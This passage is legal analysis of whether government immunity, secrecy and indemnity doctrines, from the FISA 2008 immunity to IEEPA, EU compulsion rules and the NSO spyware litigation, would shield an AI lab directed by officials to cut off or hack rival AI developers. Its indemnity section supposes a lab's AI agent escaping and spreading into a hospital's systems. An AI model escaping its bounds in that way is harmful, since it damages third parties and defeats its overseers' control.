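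A legal defense doesn't help a company if the judge isn't convinced that it is valid, or postpones the question. The phone companies that customers sued over government surveillance had this problem. The Wiretap Act already protected any of them that had a court order or a written certification, but the government claimed that whether any particular company had helped was a state secret. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 Amendments Act of 2007* (2007) explains that a company with the right papers therefore could not produce them, and that a company that had never helped could not prove it.

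Secrecy can also prevent a company from recovering money from the government. In *General Dynamics*, two contractors had fallen almost two years behind on a $4.8 billion contract for a stealth aircraft. The Navy ended the contract and demanded about $1.35 billion back. The contractors replied that the government had withheld what it knew about building such aircraft, but they could not litigate that defense without exposing military secrets.

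The Supreme Court unanimously left both sides where they stood when the suit began. The government could not recover its $1.35 billion through the courts, and the contractors could not collect the $1.2 billion that a lower court had once awarded them.

The ruling concerned a contract dispute with the government, so it would not stop the start-up from suing the lab. It matters more if the lab has a secret letter from an intelligence agency promising to repay any damages. Under *Totten*, a court would probably refuse to enforce that promise, just as the Supreme Court refused to enforce the agreement to pay the spy.

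### The phone companies and the surveillance program

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, President Bush let the National Security Agency (NSA) intercept some international calls and emails of people in the United States without warrants. Officials sent phone companies written requests for help at regular intervals. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence reviewed the letters and found that officials wrote in every one that the President had authorized the activity. In all but one, they also wrote that the Attorney General had found it lawful. In the exception, which covered less than 60 days, they cited the President's counsel instead.

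The New York Times revealed the program in December 2005. Customers then filed more than 40 suits, claiming hundreds of billions of dollars in total. In *Hepting v. AT&T*, the plaintiffs alleged that phone companies had given the NSA direct access to nearly all the communications passing through their American facilities.

The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Hepting v. AT&T* records that in July 2006 Judge Vaughn Walker refused to dismiss the case over either state secrets or AT&T's claimed immunity. He reasoned that the government and AT&T had already admitted enough that the program's existence was no longer secret. Jeppesen won its case even though the CIA flights were also public knowledge. A lawyer advising either company when it agreed to help could hardly have predicted both results.

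### How Congress ended the suits

On July 10, 2008, President Bush signed the FISA Amendments Act, which changed the 1978 law on intelligence surveillance inside the United States. Section 802 created a procedure for ending suits against those who had assisted an intelligence agency:

1. The Attorney General certifies to the court that the company's conduct falls within one of five categories. Several cover help given under a court order or another ordinary legal authority. One covers the Bush program and applies to help given between September 11, 2001, and January 17, 2007. The company must have had a written request from the Attorney General or the head of an intelligence agency (or a deputy), indicating that the President had authorized the activity and that it was lawful. The last category covers a company that did not help at all.
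2. If the Attorney General declares that disclosure would harm national security, the judge reads the certification in private and may not reveal which category applies.
3. The judge must dismiss the suit if "substantial evidence" supports the certification. Liu explains that this means a reasonable person could accept it, even if the judge would have reached a different conclusion.

Attorney General Michael Mukasey filed a certification soon afterward, and Judge Walker dismissed the suits in 2009. The Ninth Circuit affirmed in December 2011, in an opinion that FindLaw lists under *In re National Security Agency Telecommunications Records Litigation*.

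The customers argued that the procedure let the Attorney General repeal surveillance law case by case, much like the line-item veto that the Supreme Court had struck down in 1998. The Ninth Circuit replied that he only triggered a defense that Congress had written. The customers also objected that Congress had given him no standard for deciding when to certify, but the court found the five categories definite enough, since the Supreme Court had upheld standards as vague as "public interest". Finally, they complained that Congress had denied them access to the courts, and the court answered that they could still sue the government.

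That last answer has since become less convincing. On the same day, the Ninth Circuit revived a parallel suit against the government, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Jewel v. National Security Agency*. But a trial judge ended that case in 2019, partly because of state secrets, and the Ninth Circuit agreed in 2021. In *Al-Haramain Islamic Foundation, et al v. Barack Obama, et al* (2012), the Ninth Circuit acknowledged that another group of plaintiffs had faced "a moving and shrinking target", but ruled that the United States had not consented to pay damages under the provision they relied on.

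### Should Congress reward companies for trusting officials?

Supporters of the 2008 immunity argued that intelligence agencies depend on private companies, which would hesitate to help again if earlier help had exposed them to ruinous lawsuits. The companies had acted soon after a terrorist attack, on written assurances from senior officials, and could not defend themselves without using secret documents. Supporters thought it unfair to hold them liable for a program the government had designed.

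Opponents replied that Congress had created penalties for illegal surveillance to deter it. Senator Russ Feingold called the immunity a "get out of jail free" card that would encourage companies to ignore the law again. Phone companies were also among the few parties outside the government that could have refused to take part. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, which supported immunity, conceded that the companies had an "unparalleled ability" to insist on proper legal papers. The immunity gave no benefit to Qwest, a large phone company that had refused an NSA request for customer records because it came without a court order, according to its former chief executive's lawyer.

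The disagreement is over whether the companies' trust was reasonable, and Congress chose not to let a court decide that. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse proposed that the Attorney General also certify a company's "good faith and reasonable belief" that its conduct was lawful. An amendment from Senator Arlen Specter would have blocked dismissal if a judge found the program unconstitutional. The Senate adopted neither amendment. The law therefore protected a company that had the required letter, even if its own lawyers had thought the letter was wrong.

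Supporters had a stronger argument about secrecy. A company shouldn't lose a lawsuit because the government forbids it to show its evidence. But letting judges read that evidence in private would have solved this problem without a new immunity for the Bush program. Section 802 lets judges do this for companies that have a court order or another of the ordinary authorizations.

The Senate committee wanted to limit the damage to companies' incentives by calling the immunity a "one-time response" to an unparalleled experience. Companies may still conclude that Congress will grant immunity again after the next emergency, but relying on that would be risky. In October 2001, no company could have known that Congress would act almost seven years later, or which letters it would accept.

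Even the finished statute left some uncertainty. Liu noted that the Attorney General could apparently certify only to a court with a pending suit. A customer could therefore wait to sue until a new administration took office and hope that its Attorney General would not certify.

The directed lab can slightly improve its chances of getting retroactive immunity by insisting on a written request from the Attorney General or an agency head. A phone call from a White House adviser would not have met the 2008 conditions. Section 802 is unlikely to cover an intrusion into the start-up's servers, because the authorities it lists for future cases concern surveillance rather than sabotage.

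### An indemnity agreed in advance

Public Law 85-804, passed in 1958, lets the Defense Department and some other agencies promise to cover a contractor's losses from unusually hazardous or nuclear risks. The head of the agency has the power to approve such a promise. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Contract clause*, the contracting officer inserts the standard wording once the approving official has approved the promise. A company without the clause cannot expect a court to imply one, since the Agent Orange manufacturers lost on that argument in *Hercules*.

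The standard clause, the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Indemnification Under Public Law 85-804* (1984), covers claims by outsiders for death, injury, and damage to or loss of use of property, including reasonable legal and settlement costs. The contract must define the hazardous risk, so the lab has to identify the danger before anything goes wrong. Insurance pays first, and the lab bears its own deductible.

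Suppose the lab whose AI agent spread to a hospital has a Defense Department contract that defines such an escape as an unusually hazardous risk. The hospital loses the use of its systems, and its claim and the lab's legal costs come to $45 million. The lab's insurance has a $1 million deductible and pays up to $15 million above that, so the government would owe the remaining $29 million.

If the lab had cut its insurance to $5 million after the agency approved the clause, the government would still owe only $29 million, because reducing coverage does not increase the government's share. The lab would have to pay $11 million itself.

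The agency head must also find the amount "just and reasonable" before the government pays anything, which gives the agency some control even after it has made the promise. If the lab's senior managers caused the harm deliberately, the lab loses its protection for damage to its own property and against the government's claims. Even then, the clause's wording does not remove protection against claims by outsiders such as the hospital, although an agency head might hesitate to call such a payment just.

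Research contracts may need indemnity under two statutes. DFARS's *Indemnification under contracts involving both research and development and other work*, a Defense Department procurement rule, requires officials to use 10 U.S.C. 3861 for any research they can indemnify under it. Public Law 85-804 covers only the rest of the contract. A contract to develop an AI agent and then operate it could easily need both.

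None of this is designed for antitrust claims. A start-up that lost its computing capacity could perhaps describe that as loss of use of property, but its claim for triple damages would be about lost competition. The agency would also have to define a competitor's suit as an unusually hazardous risk, which seems very unlikely. The promise doesn't cover criminal fines either, because they are owed to the government, which is a party to the contract rather than an outsider.

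### Suing the government in the contractor's place

The atomic weapons testing statute (50 U.S.C. 2783) protects contractors more completely. If someone sues a contractor for injury, death or property loss from radiation, and the claim arises from the contractor's work in the testing program, the Attorney General can certify that the statute applies. The suit then becomes one against the United States, and the plaintiff cannot pursue the contractor. The contractor does not have to show that it followed its instructions, as it would under *Yearsley*.

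The plaintiff may recover nothing, because the suit proceeds under the Federal Tort Claims Act and the government keeps its defenses, including the exception for discretionary choices. In 1987 the Ninth Circuit upheld the substitution of the government as defendant in suits that veterans and civilians had brought over atmospheric nuclear tests, and their claims then failed because of the government's defenses. Congress set up a separate compensation program in 1990.

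Congress passed the first version of the statute in 1984, more than 20 years after the last of the atmospheric tests, so this was another case of contractors receiving protection after they had done the work. A contractor that joined the testing program today could read the statute before joining.

### Would Congress do the same for AI companies?

In August 2026, the Congressional Research Service cited the atomic testing law as an example of how Congress can block suits against government contractors. A similar law for AI work would greatly benefit the directed lab, particularly if it covered antitrust claims. The Sherman Act does not apply to the United States, so the start-up's antitrust claim would fail if the government replaced the lab as defendant. A fair statute would have to give the start-up some other way to recover its losses.

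Recent proposals to protect AI companies have had other aims. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would protect developers from some civil suits over AI tools that doctors, lawyers and other professionals use, if the developers publish certain information about their models. The bill is not aimed at work for the government. The administration's program against foreign cybercriminals is closer to the lab's situation, but its protections for companies were still unsettled in October 2026.

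### What the lab could know before a secret intrusion

Suppose the Defense Department secretly hires the lab to disable the start-up's next system. The contract's indemnity covers only harm that the lab's software does to other networks. On March 1 the lab breaks in. The start-up loses $40 million, and a hospital on another network loses $10 million.

The lab could have predicted fairly well how the hospital's claim would be treated, because it had the clause in writing and knew which risk the clause covered. But it could not be sure that the agency head would approve the payment. If the government later insisted that the contract itself was a state secret, the lab might also be unable to enforce the promise in court.

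The lab had much less basis for expecting protection from the start-up's claim. Suppose its lawyers thought there was a 30 percent chance that secrecy would end the suit, and a 10 percent chance that Congress would pass an immunity if secrecy did not. Even with those estimates, which are probably generous, the lab would have an expected loss of about $25 million before legal costs. It could have reduced that figure before March 1 only by negotiating a broader indemnity or declining the contract.

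## How far the protection reaches when the rival is foreign

The President has more power over a company's dealings with a foreign rival than over its dealings with an American one. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), the basis of most American economic sanctions, lets the President declare a national emergency over a threat from abroad and then restrict transactions in property in which foreigners have an interest. The act also protects companies that obey, in some respects more broadly than Section 707 of the DPA does. But Congress can bind only American courts, and a foreign rival may be able to sue or file a complaint in its own country.

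### The emergency powers immunity clause

The official text of the clause, 50 U.S.C. 1702(a)(3), is on GovInfo. Its first sentence gives anyone who complies with a "regulation, instruction, or direction" under the act a "full acquittance and discharge for all purposes" of their obligation. The second sentence bars courts from holding a person liable for anything done or omitted in good faith in reliance on the act or on a direction issued under it.

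The first sentence is easier to understand alongside an older law on wartime and banking emergencies, which used almost the same words for a "payment, conveyance, transfer, assignment, or delivery of property" that the government had directed (12 U.S.C. 95a, reproduced by OpenJurist). If officials made a bank hand over a foreign depositor's money, the bank no longer owed it to the depositor. The Treasury Department repeated this wording for companies that had to transfer Iranian assets after the hostage crisis of 1979 to 1981 (31 C.F.R. 535.219, in CustomsMobile's *Discharge of obligation by compliance with this part*).

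The second sentence matters more in a supply cut-off. Suppose the Shanghai laboratory rents 5,000 chips from the directed lab for $2 million a month and has paid for March in advance. On March 1 the Treasury Department directs the lab to stop supplying the chips. An American court should reject a claim for breach of contract, because the lab "omitted" to supply them in reliance on the direction. The advance payment still wouldn't belong to the lab, which under a typical sanctions order would have to hold the $2 million in a frozen account until the government licensed its release.

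Courts seem to have interpreted this clause very rarely, so the best guidance comes from cases on the older law. In *Cities Service Co. v. McGrath* (1952), the government seized the right to payment on an American company's bonds, although the bonds were abroad. The company feared having to pay twice if a bondholder sued it in a foreign court. The Supreme Court upheld the seizure. It considered the company safe in American courts and added that if a foreign court made it pay again, it could recover the second payment from the United States as compensation for a taking of property.

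The directed lab could not count on the same remedy, because in *Cities Service* the government was collecting the debt for itself, while in the lab's case it would only have forbidden a sale. *Omnia*, the case about the requisitioned steel, suggests that frustrating a contract is not a taking.

IEEPA also has no equivalent of the DPA provision that rules out defenses to antitrust claims. The words "held liable in any court" in IEEPA are not limited to debts and contracts, so read literally they cover a refusal to supply that would otherwise violate the Sherman Act. A judge might resist this reading, since Congress was probably thinking of debts and contracts, but the lab would have a good argument if the direction required exactly the refusal at issue.

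The lab must have acted in good faith, a term the act doesn't define. A company that sincerely followed a direction later found invalid probably qualifies, because the good-faith requirement would have little effect if the clause covered only valid directions. This could matter, since the emergency tariffs that the Supreme Court struck down were also imposed under IEEPA. A lab that proposed the direction in order to remove a competitor would have more trouble proving good faith.

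### Why the act suits a cut-off better than an intrusion

According to *International Emergency Economic Powers Act*, an online guide that reproduces the act's main provisions, the President may "direct and compel, nullify, void, prevent or prohibit" the dealings the act covers. The people or property involved must be subject to American jurisdiction. This power clearly covers an order to stop renting chips in Oregon to a laboratory in Shanghai. It normally doesn't cover the start-up in Texas, although officials might try to use the act if a Chinese investor had an interest in the property.

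A direction to withhold AI models would be easier to challenge than one to withhold chips. The act does not let the President regulate the import or export of information and informational materials in any format. In 2020 two federal judges relied partly on this exception when they blocked orders against TikTok. The Shanghai laboratory could argue that a model's answers are information too.

An intrusion fits the act much less well. The laboratory's servers are in China, and disabling them is not a dealing in property in any ordinary sense. The power to confiscate foreign property, which Congress added in 2001, applies only when the United States is in armed hostilities or foreigners have attacked it, only against those responsible, and only to property within American jurisdiction. The President can hardly have a wider power to make a company wreck foreign property in peacetime.

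The government could reply that it was only directing how the lab used its own computers in California. On that theory, though, the act would authorize almost anything a company can do with its equipment. The lab would do better to rely on the exception for intelligence and law enforcement activity in 18 U.S.C. 1030(f), if an agency closely controlled the operation.

### When European law excuses obedience

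A company that restricts competition in Europe on a government's orders can rely on a rule from *Ladbroke Racing*. French law allowed only certain horse racing companies to organize totalizator betting, in which the winners share a common pool. In 1989 Ladbroke, a British bookmaker, complained to the European Commission, the EU's executive, about France and its ten main racing companies, according to an earlier ruling in the case on BAILII. The Commission rejected the complaint about the companies' conduct. The court's adviser gave an opinion on the appeal (Cosmas (1997), in *Commission of the European Communities and French Republic v Ladbroke Racing Ltd*), which concerned whether the Commission could reject that complaint before examining whether the French legislation was compatible with EU law.

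In a 1997 judgment, the EU's Court of Justice held that the competition rules cover only what companies do on their own initiative. A company escapes them if national law requires the conduct or eliminates any possibility of competing. The rules still apply if the law leaves room for independent conduct that could restrict competition.

The Court of Justice of the European Communities considered this rule in *Consorzio Industrie Fiammiferi* (2003), a case about the Italian match industry. A 1923 decree had required match manufacturers to join a consortium. The government set the price of matches, and a committee divided production among the members. The Italian competition authority investigated after a German manufacturer complained that it was having difficulty selling in Italy. The consortium argued that the law had left its members nothing to compete over.

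The Court left the final assessment to an Italian court but gave reasons to doubt this answer. Companies can compete on things other than price, and the law set no criteria for dividing production. Four of the five committee members represented manufacturers, so they could outvote the official who chaired the committee. The investigation had also found that members exchanged quotas among themselves, which the law did not provide for.

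The Court also explained that if the law left a company no choice, regulators cannot punish it for its past conduct, even if the law itself violated EU rules. The company is also protected against claims by other companies. This protection ends once a regulator's decision to set the law aside becomes final. If the law merely encouraged the conduct, the company remains liable, although the encouragement can reduce its fine.

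### Does an order from Washington count?

Both cases concerned the laws of EU member states. An air freight dispute that ended in February 2026 shows that an order from a non-member state can also protect a company. Macfarlanes' *Final boarding call*, a law firm's commentary, explains that the Commission had fined 19 airlines a total of €776 million for coordinating surcharges and refusing to pay commission on them. The EU's lower court excused SAS Cargo for routes from Thailand because the Thai Department of Aviation had set the surcharge rate. The court rejected the same defense for routes from Hong Kong, Japan, India and Singapore.

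In SAS Cargo's appeal, the Court of Justice denied the defense wherever a company could have avoided harming competition, even if the government involved was outside the EU. SAS Cargo had argued that a non-EU government's regulation or encouragement of the conduct should be enough. This argument has some merit, because a company often can't safely ignore a foreign regulator's encouragement. But accepting it would let any government help its exporters overcharge European customers just by approving of the practice.

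In Brussels, a White House request would therefore not help the directed lab, while a binding direction under IEEPA might. Even a binding direction could leave the lab some choice, because sanctions rules usually let a company apply for a license to continue a forbidden transaction. A European regulator could argue that a lab that never applied had chosen the cut-off. It is also unclear whether European judges would accept an order aimed at a developer in Paris as readily as they accepted a surcharge on flights from Thailand.

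The lab cannot avoid European law by making the decision in California. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Airfreight cartel* (2026) explains that the Commission can punish conduct abroad if it was foreseeable that the conduct would have immediate and substantial effects in the EU. According to Macfarlanes, the Commission only has to show that such effects were probable.

### The Chinese vitamin C exporters

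American courts face the same problem when foreign companies invoke their own governments' orders. Under the doctrine of foreign sovereign compulsion, a company can defend itself against an antitrust claim by showing that a foreign government compelled the conduct. In *Interamerican Refining Corp. v. Texaco Maracaibo* (1970), Venezuelan officials had forbidden oil companies to supply a particular American refiner, and a federal trial court in Delaware held that this compulsion was a complete defense.

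Compulsion is harder to judge when the parties dispute what the foreign law required. American buyers of vitamin C alleged that four Chinese exporters had agreed to raise prices and restrict supply. China's Ministry of Commerce told the trial court that Chinese law had required them to coordinate. The court was not persuaded, partly because China had told the World Trade Organization that it no longer controlled vitamin C exports. Hebei Welcome and its parent company went to trial after the other defendants settled. They lost, and the court tripled the damages.

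The Second Circuit reversed in 2016 because it thought it had to accept the ministry's account if that account was reasonable. In 2018 the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. According to SCOTUSblog's *Animal Science Products, Inc. v. Hebei Welcome Pharmaceutical Co. Ltd*, it held that a federal court owes a foreign government's submission "respectful consideration" but does not have to treat it as conclusive. The weight depends on the circumstances, as the legal blog post *Much-awaited US Supreme Court decision has been rendered* notes. The Supreme Court mentioned these considerations:

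- how clear, thorough and well supported the statement is;
- its context and purpose;
- how transparent the foreign legal system is;
- the role and authority of whoever made the statement;
- whether it is consistent with the government's earlier positions.

The exporters won anyway when the case returned to the Second Circuit. According to Justia's *Animal Science Products, Inc. v. Hebei Welcome Pharmaceutical Co. Ltd* (2021), the court considered the ministry's views carefully but also read the regulations itself, along with administrative documents and industry reports from the time. It concluded that China had required the companies to collude on export prices and quantities. It then weighed this conflict with American law against other principles of international comity, the respect courts give to other countries' laws and interests, and ordered the trial court to dismiss the case.

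Foreign sovereign compulsion would not help the directed lab if Washington gave the order and the rival sued in America, because the order would not come from a foreign government. But a court abroad might examine an American order much as American courts examine foreign ones. The lab would want a written order with penalties for disobedience, and officials who described it consistently. A government brief that called the cut-off compulsory would not be very convincing if a spokesman had earlier called it voluntary.

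### WhatsApp's suit against a spyware company

The case of NSO Group, an Israeli company, is the closest courts have come to judging an intrusion by the directed lab. NSO makes Pegasus, a program that can take over a phone without its owner clicking on anything, and it says it sells only to governments. In 2019 WhatsApp, which Meta owns, sued NSO in California over the use of WhatsApp to target about 1,400 people. NSO replied that it had acted for foreign governments and should share the immunity of their officials.

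The Ninth Circuit rejected this argument in November 2021. It held that the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976 determines which entities share a foreign state's immunity, and that a private company does not qualify just because its customers are governments. The Justice Department later told the Supreme Court that it wasn't ready to endorse such an absolute rule. But it said NSO was not entitled to immunity in any case, and that no foreign government had supported NSO's claim. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2023. NSO had been able to appeal before trial, which a contractor relying on *Yearsley* cannot do after *GEO Group*.

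In December 2024 Judge Phyllis Hamilton found NSO liable for violating the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, California's computer crime law and WhatsApp's terms of service. A jury then awarded WhatsApp about $445,000 in compensation and, under California law, $167 million in punitive damages. In October 2025 Hamilton found the punitive award excessive and reduced it to nine times the compensation, so NSO owed about $4.4 million in all (Kovacs, 2025, *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million*).

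Hamilton also barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp's users. NSO had warned that such an injunction could put it out of business, so the ban may well have been worse for the company than the damages. WhatsApp later accused NSO of violating the injunction. A Meta investigator reported 23 new accounts with technical signs that Meta associated with NSO's testing (Smalley, 2026, *Judge denies WhatsApp’s bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*). WhatsApp also complained of malicious links sent in 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *WhatsApp loses contempt bid against NSO over 23 alleged spyware accounts*).

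On October 16, 2026, Hamilton refused to hold NSO in contempt but left the injunction in place. WhatsApp had withheld details of how it identified the accounts, to avoid teaching spyware companies how to escape detection, and she thought WhatsApp had taken "a calculated risk". A rival of the directed lab could face the same choice between proving an intrusion and keeping its detection methods secret.

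Other victims have had less success than WhatsApp. In September 2026 a federal court in California dismissed a suit that journalists from El Faro, a Central American news organization, had brought against NSO. The journalists plan to appeal (Knight First Amendment Institute's *Court Dismisses Journalists' Case Against Spyware Manufacturer NSO Group*).

The directed lab would be in a stronger position than NSO in an American court if the FBI or an intelligence agency had lawfully authorized the operation, since NSO's government customers could not authorize anything under American law. The lab would lose this advantage in a foreign court. It might also look worse than NSO because it would have entered the rival's systems itself, while NSO maintained that its customers operated Pegasus.

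### Obeying Washington with staff and assets abroad

Suppose the directed lab has a data center near Frankfurt, 40 employees in Shanghai and $30 million in a Chinese bank. Under IEEPA, the Treasury Department directs the lab to stop supplying the Shanghai laboratory and a Paris developer in which a Chinese fund owns a large stake, and the lab does exactly that.

The immunity clause should protect the lab from both customers in American courts. In Europe, the Commission can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover, or $2 billion for a lab with $20 billion in sales. The lab has a serious defense there if the direction left it no choice, but not if the direction required only "appropriate steps".

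A 1996 EU regulation even bars EU companies, including the lab's German subsidiary, from complying with certain American sanctions. In *Bank Melli Iran v. Telekom Deutschland* (2021), the Court of Justice applied it to a German phone company that had ended an Iranian bank's contracts, even though no American official had specifically ordered the company to do so. The Court allowed for an exception if keeping the contracts would cause disproportionate losses. The regulation covers only listed American laws, mostly about Iran and Cuba, so it would affect the lab only if the EU added the AI measure to the list.

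China's position is harsher. Its Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 forbids anyone to carry out discriminatory foreign measures against Chinese citizens and organizations, and lets the victims sue in Chinese courts. In such a suit, the Shanghai laboratory's best evidence would be the same direction that excuses the lab in California. If the laboratory won $50 million, it could collect the $30 million in the Chinese bank. It would probably struggle to collect the rest in the United States, where a court could refuse to enforce a judgment that punished the lab for obeying American law.

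An intrusion would put the lab's employees at greater risk than its bank accounts. In 2009 an Italian court convicted 22 CIA employees and an Air Force officer in their absence for abducting an Egyptian cleric in Milan. Portugal later detained one of them at Italy's request. They worked directly for the United States, and a private company's engineers would have a weaker claim to protection. If the lab ran the intrusion through its Frankfurt data center, engineers in California could stay out of Europe, but the technicians there would already be within reach of German prosecutors.
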